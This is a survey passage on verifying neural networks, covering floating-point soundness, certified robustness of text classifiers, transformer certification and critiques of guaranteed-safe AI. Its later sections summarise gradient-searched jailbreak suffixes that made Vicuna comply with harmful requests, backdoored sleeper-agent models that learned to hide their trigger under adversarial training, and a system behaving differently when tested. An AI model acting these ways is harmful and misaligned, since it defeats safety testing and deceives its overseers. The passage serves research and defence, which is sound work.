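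Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds contain the deployed network's result when the machine always performs operations in the same order and the verifier matches its order, precision and rounding rule. Many machines change the order from run to run, and finding the order that gives the most extreme result is probably NP-hard. Sorting the numbers by size does not solve the problem. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with the same number of digits after the point, is a possible alternative because its rounding errors are easier to bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding for certificates based on limits to how fast a network's output can change.

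ACT checks for programming mistakes, such as the one in average pooling, that sound rounding does not prevent. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the observed values lie within its computed bounds, which takes little compute. A value outside its bounds reveals a mistake even if the specification is true. The check can miss errors because it only covers the sampled inputs, and ACT still made ten errors in the 2026 competition.

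A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Isac and colleagues added this to Marabou in 2022. For example, suppose the specification requires h(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) to be positive for x between −1 and 1. A violation would need the two ReLU outputs to add up to at least 1.5. A proof could rule this out by treating each side of zero separately. On either side, one output is zero and the other is at most 1, so the sum cannot reach 1.5.

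The proof lists the cases and, for each one, the multipliers that make the constraints add up to a contradiction. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region and repeats the sums, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. It doesn't rely on the code that chose the splits or found the multipliers, so mistakes in that code can't produce a false proof that passes. A checker that handled average pooling correctly would have rejected proofs based on auto_LiRPA's faulty bounds.

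So far, only verifiers modified to produce such proofs can supply them, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the proofs therefore cannot be used to test the many other tools. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs from every participant. Even then, the proofs would describe the theoretical network. A checker using exact fractions would compute the precision detector's output as 1 and could accept a valid proof that the network containing it is robust, even though that network would misclassify nearly every digit on a 32-bit machine.

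## Sentence classifiers and language models

Pixels, distances and speeds are already numbers, so a specification for an image classifier or an aircraft network can refer to its inputs directly. Sentences have to be converted into numbers first, so a proof about a text classifier covers a set of numerical inputs, and someone still has to find out which sentences produce them.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark has two classifiers for situations where misreading a sentence could cause harm. One has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because some laws require chatbots to disclose this. The other has to recognise medical questions, so that a chatbot can avoid giving dangerous advice. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) explains how such classifiers and their specifications are built.

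### From paraphrases to boxes

The language model Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into an embedding, which here is a list of 30 numbers. It was trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. The classifier's only input is this embedding. The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and two outputs, "positive" for the questions it must detect and "negative" for everything else.

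Each specification starts from one positive sentence:

1. Generate variants of the sentence, with typos ("Are you a robt?"), missing or repeated words, and rephrasings written by the language model Vicuna.
2. Compute the embedding of every variant.
3. For each of the 30 coordinates, record the smallest and largest value. These limits define a box.
4. Require the classifier to answer "positive" at every point in the box.

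If the embeddings had two coordinates instead of 30, three variants might be at (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.7). The box around them would run from 0.2 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second. It would include the corner (0.3, 0.7), where there is no variant. To reduce this empty space, Casadio and colleagues first rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the sentences vary most. For example, the box around (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a whole square with the original axes, but only a line segment if one axis passes through both points.

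Larger regions around a sentence contain more of its variants but are harder to verify. Casadio and colleagues first tried cubes around each sentence. When the cubes extended 0.005 in each direction, the verifier ERAN proved 89% of those for robot questions and 98% of those for medical ones, but the cubes contained only 2% and 0.1% of newly generated variants. Cubes ten times as wide contained 38% and 28%, but ERAN proved none of the robot cubes and 5% of the medical ones. Boxes built from word edits, with about the same volume as the larger robot cubes, contained 48% of the variants. The verifier Marabou proved 12% of these boxes, compared with 2% of the cubes. The comparison favours the boxes, though, because some of the test variants came from the same kinds of edits used to build them.

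### Boxes proved with and without training

Casadio and colleagues trained the classifier on the worst points that PGD found inside the boxes, to make more of the boxes provable. PGD's step size in each direction varies with the width of the box in that direction, as in the drone experiments. The table shows the share of boxes that Marabou proved. "Variants added" means ordinary training on a dataset enlarged with the altered sentences. The rephrasings here come from a model called Polyjuice.

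| Boxes built from | Ordinary training | Variants added | PGD inside the boxes | PGD inside cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, typos | 4.9% | 8.5% | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Robot questions, word edits | 11.7% | 11.3% | 45.1% | 41.9% |
| Medical questions, typos | 64.0% | 37.1% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions, rephrasings | 61.6% | 38.2% | 82.2% | 66.2% |

PGD training helped in every row and lowered test accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Adding the variants to the data made medical boxes much harder to prove. That method trains the network only at the variants, so it doesn't address violations elsewhere in the box. These figures can't be compared with certified accuracy for images, because the boxes surround training sentences rather than test sentences.

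Marabou's figures also understate how many boxes are free of violations. For the network and boxes behind the 82.2% figure, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4%.

Boxes built from safeNLP's mixture of typos, word edits and Vicuna rephrasings are harder to prove. PGD training raised the share of boxes proved from 2.6% to 15.9% for robot questions and from 58.7% to 70.6% for medical ones. Discarding variants whose embeddings were far from the original's raised the shares to 21.9% and 73.5%. The benchmark's designers had trained both networks with PGD inside such boxes, but in the 2026 competition α,β-CROWN still proved 39% of the benchmark's boxes and found violations in all the others, so a better verifier could not prove more.

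The share of boxes proved should not be the only measure, because every specification requires a positive answer, and a network that always answered "positive" would satisfy them all. PGD training moved the robot classifier slightly in that direction. On test sentences, the classifier caught 98.6% of the questions it was meant to catch, up from 91.3%, but the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 95.7% to 85.0%. Casadio and colleagues accept some false alarms because wrongly refusing a harmless question makes a chatbot inconvenient but not dangerous.

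### What a proved box says about sentences

The embedding gap that Cordeiro and colleagues describe is especially large for text, because a box in embedding space has to represent a meaning. The gap affects violations as well as proofs, since most points in a box correspond to no sentence and nobody can invert Sentence-BERT to recover a sentence from an arbitrary point. Each of the 662 violations in the competition is a real failure of the small classifier, but there may be no sentence a user could enter to trigger it.

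Real questions can also fall outside every proved box. In the best experiments with the full mixture, proved boxes contained 21.7% of the robot variants and 70.6% of the medical ones. These figures are close to the percentages of boxes proved, as one would expect if the boxes were drawn around the same variants used for testing. They don't measure how often a proved box would contain a new user's wording.

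The boxes can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. Vicuna rephrased a message asking whether the chatbot was human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rephrasings from the robot dataset. One judged that the label was still right for only 78% of them, and the other for only 70%. Casadio and colleagues also searched the proved boxes for variants of negative sentences, and found some in at most three robot boxes and no medical ones. This is reassuring, but the search covered only sentences generated from the same datasets.

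The verifier takes Sentence-BERT's output as given, so the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT itself, which has 22 million parameters, far more than the classifier. Results were worse with a larger embedding model of 2.7 billion parameters, for which Marabou proved only 11.6% of the robot boxes and 24.9% of the medical ones after PGD training.

The classifier is meant to filter questions before they reach a large language model. If it recognises a sensitive question, a simple program with fixed answers replies instead. A filter could also check directly whether a question's embedding lies in one of the boxes, and give the fixed answer if so. This would provide the same guarantee for every box, including those with violations, without verifying a network. The classifier is useful mainly for questions outside the boxes, where there is no proof.

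### Interval training against word substitutions

Earlier work avoided much of the embedding gap by starting from a list of permitted changes to the text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed an attacker to replace each word with any of up to eight similar words. A typical film review then has about 10³¹ versions. Jia and colleagues drew a box around the vectors of each word's permitted substitutes and trained networks on interval bounds. A proof covers every version of the review because every version's vectors lie in the boxes.

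The simpler approach of merging similar words into one fails because chains of similar words can link words with very different meanings. Jia and colleagues found that such chains would connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "excellent" and "terrible".

The table gives results for a convolutional network that predicts whether a film review is positive. The attack used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising versions of a review.

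| Training | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

For the interval-trained network, the proof gives a lower bound of 74.2% on robustness on these reviews, and the attack gives an upper bound of 75.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Computing the certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, and the attack took over three hours. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the best interval-trained network had 72.7% certified accuracy.

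The method needed an extra layer that adjusts each word's vector before the box is drawn. Training could use this layer to move the vectors of substitute words so that a box fits closely around them. Without the layer, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the reviews used for tuning.

### How far certificates reach for transformers

Modern language models are transformers, whose attention layers determine how much each word influences the others. These layers multiply pairs of computed values, and interval bounds on the products can be loose because they treat the two factors as independent. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x · x lies between 0 and 1, but interval bounds give a range from −1 to 1. Jia and colleagues derived interval rules for such products and for the softmax function, which turns attention scores into proportions. They certified a small attention model,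 but the bounds become looser as models get deeper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, a transformer with about 110 million parameters.

That paper instead certified 76.5% of film reviews and 90.6% of Yelp reviews with a form of randomised smoothing. This technique classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the majority answer. If the noise added to the input vector is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within a straight-line distance of

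r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ is a lower limit on the winning class's share of the votes, p₂ is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. Some versions for text replace words at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

Smoothing doesn't require computing bounds inside the network, so it works for much larger models. Casadio and colleagues list smoothing experiments on transformers with about a billion parameters, whereas the deterministic methods they list had reached about a million. Smoothing's certificates are weaker because they apply to the majority vote rather than a single run and carry a small chance of error. The listed smoothing methods also sample 5,000 to 30,000 altered copies of each input.

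Deterministic verifiers have progressed since then. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the developers of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT listed transformers among the networks their tools support. But the transformers in the competition are small image classifiers. *ZonoGPT* (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) is aimed at large GPT models, though according to its subtitle it is only work "towards" a suitable kind of bound.

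Proofs about transformers may also require an understanding of how each one works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower limits on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. The limits were tighter when the proof used a more accurate account of how the network worked. The main obstacle was the many small errors with no apparent pattern, because a proof has to allow for them all adding up.

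### What stands in the way for large language models

Specification, search and proof are each difficult for large language models. "The model never helps anyone build a weapon" is not a formula over the model's outputs. Developers could train a second network to score answers for harm and require the score to stay low, but any proof would be only as reliable as that network's scores. The set of realistic inputs is as hard to write down as it is for images.

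Searching for counterexamples is difficult because text is discrete. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a small step from one token's vector rarely lands on another's. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. Gradients can still suggest which replacements to try. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used them to shortlist token replacements, then tested a sample of the shortlist on the model and kept the best. The resulting strings looked like gibberish, but when added to a harmful request they made the model Vicuna-7B comply in nearly every case tested.

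Bounds have to pass through dozens of attention layers, and a model that writes text also feeds each chosen token back in as input. If the bounds leave ten tokens possible at each step, a reply of 100 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions to check.

### Substitutes without proofs

AI alignment researchers have therefore proposed methods that aim for good behaviour in the worst case without proving it. The method closest to PGD training is to search for inputs that make the model behave badly and train on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone is injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, sometimes using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After training on these examples, contractors could still fool the classifier,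 but the time they needed roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

This training can also hide a problem. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then searched for prompts that provoked the misbehaviour without the trigger, and trained the models further on those prompts. This taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A search that never found the trigger would give the false impression that the misbehaviour was gone.

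#### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training changes the values inside the network instead of the text. Let h(x) be the activations at some layer for input x, and let g be the rest of the network. Training then solves

minimise over the weights the average, over examples (x, y), of the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the loss L(g(h(x) + δ), y).

The change δ is a list of real numbers, so PGD works as it does on images. Developers hope that many different inputs, including ones they never thought of, cause bad behaviour through similar activations. PGD training on safeNLP is similar because the classifier's input is the output of a language model. In both cases, the attack may find activations that no text produces. Training against them can use up capacity on failures that can't happen, and a bad input may still produce activations outside the allowed range.

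In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. It usually did better than training on altered inputs, both in accuracy on clean data and in resistance to kinds of attack not used in training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) chose changes that pushed the model towards a specific bad behaviour. Models trained this way resisted attempts to bypass their refusals better than models trained with an earlier defence that used attacking text, and the training took far less computing. The method also helped to remove planted behaviours when the researchers did not know the triggers, which addresses the problem in *Sleeper Agents* more directly.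 As with PGD, researchers can show improvement only against the attacks they try.

#### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

A third approach estimates how often a model will fail. Random sampling does not work for very rare failures. If an output has a probability of one in 100 million, 65,000 random inputs will almost certainly not produce it, so the estimate will be zero.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared better methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they had measured with about four billion samples, and allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for this by giving those inputs less weight. An input that is a million times more likely to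 be drawn than it should be counts a millionth as much. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and estimates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the output.

Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But its estimate can be far too low if the search misses a group of inputs that produce the output. Importance sampling also requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody knows for the messages people send to a chatbot.

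Jones, Tong and colleagues worked with much larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They measured the probability that the model would respond badly to each test question, then used the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict the worst case in sets up to a thousand times larger than the one they had tested. These forecasts assume that the later questions come from the same source, so they would not cover a new kind of attack.

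### Guarantees as a safety strategy

Some researchers consider these substitutes inadequate for powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour meets the specification in that model. Goodfellow and Papernot's argument against relying on tests also applies here, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave differently during it.

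Critics reply that the proof would be about the model of the world, and that model may be wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world detailed enough for strong guarantees about AI's effects. Advocates answer that a model can be conservative instead of exact, and that a monitor can switch to a safe backup when events don't match the model. The racing car's safety filter used this approach, though its backup controller still hit obstacles in simulation.

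Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to the way researchers present existing certificates. A certificate for a deployed classifier shows that its answer is constant near the input, but the answer may still be wrong. Suppose a classifier answers "safe" when x is above zero. An attacker takes a dangerous input at x = −0.1 and moves it by 0.5, to 0.4. The classifier now answers "safe", with a valid certificate of radius 0.4. Certified accuracy avoids this problem in research because the test images are unaltered and have known labels, but a deployed system's inputs may have been altered and their correct labels are unknown.

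Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate rules out a changed answer if its radius is at least as large as the attacker's limit. In the example, an attacker limited to changes of 0.4 could not have reached that point. This defence works only if something enforces the limit, and attackers can make larger changes or different kinds of changes. Cullen and colleagues mention rotated images, which the usual certificates are unlikely to cover, and planted backdoors.

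Verifiers can handle some of these other changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes one benchmark that covers images sheared by a generative network and another that covers movements of a camera in a room. The camera specifications are still far from practical, because the example limits are only 0.01 millimetres and 0.00025 degrees.

Certificates might even help attackers narrow their search, because they show where no change can succeed. Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is sensible for a private system, but anyone who has a model's weights can compute the certificates. Cullen and colleagues also worry that the word "guarantee" will persuade companies to neglect other protections. More precise claims would help. For example, Casadio and colleagues recommend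 reporting how many new sentences the proved boxes contain and how many boxes include sentences with the wrong meaning.

The last objection is that verifying large models takes too much computation. Cullen and colleagues describe bound propagation as infeasible for complex models, and Casadio and colleagues doubt that verifiers will ever catch up with the growth of language models. Casadio and colleagues instead verify a small filter placed in front of the language model. The guarantee then applies only to questions whose embeddings fall in the proved boxes, and it doesn't cover how the language model answers the questions that the filter lets through.
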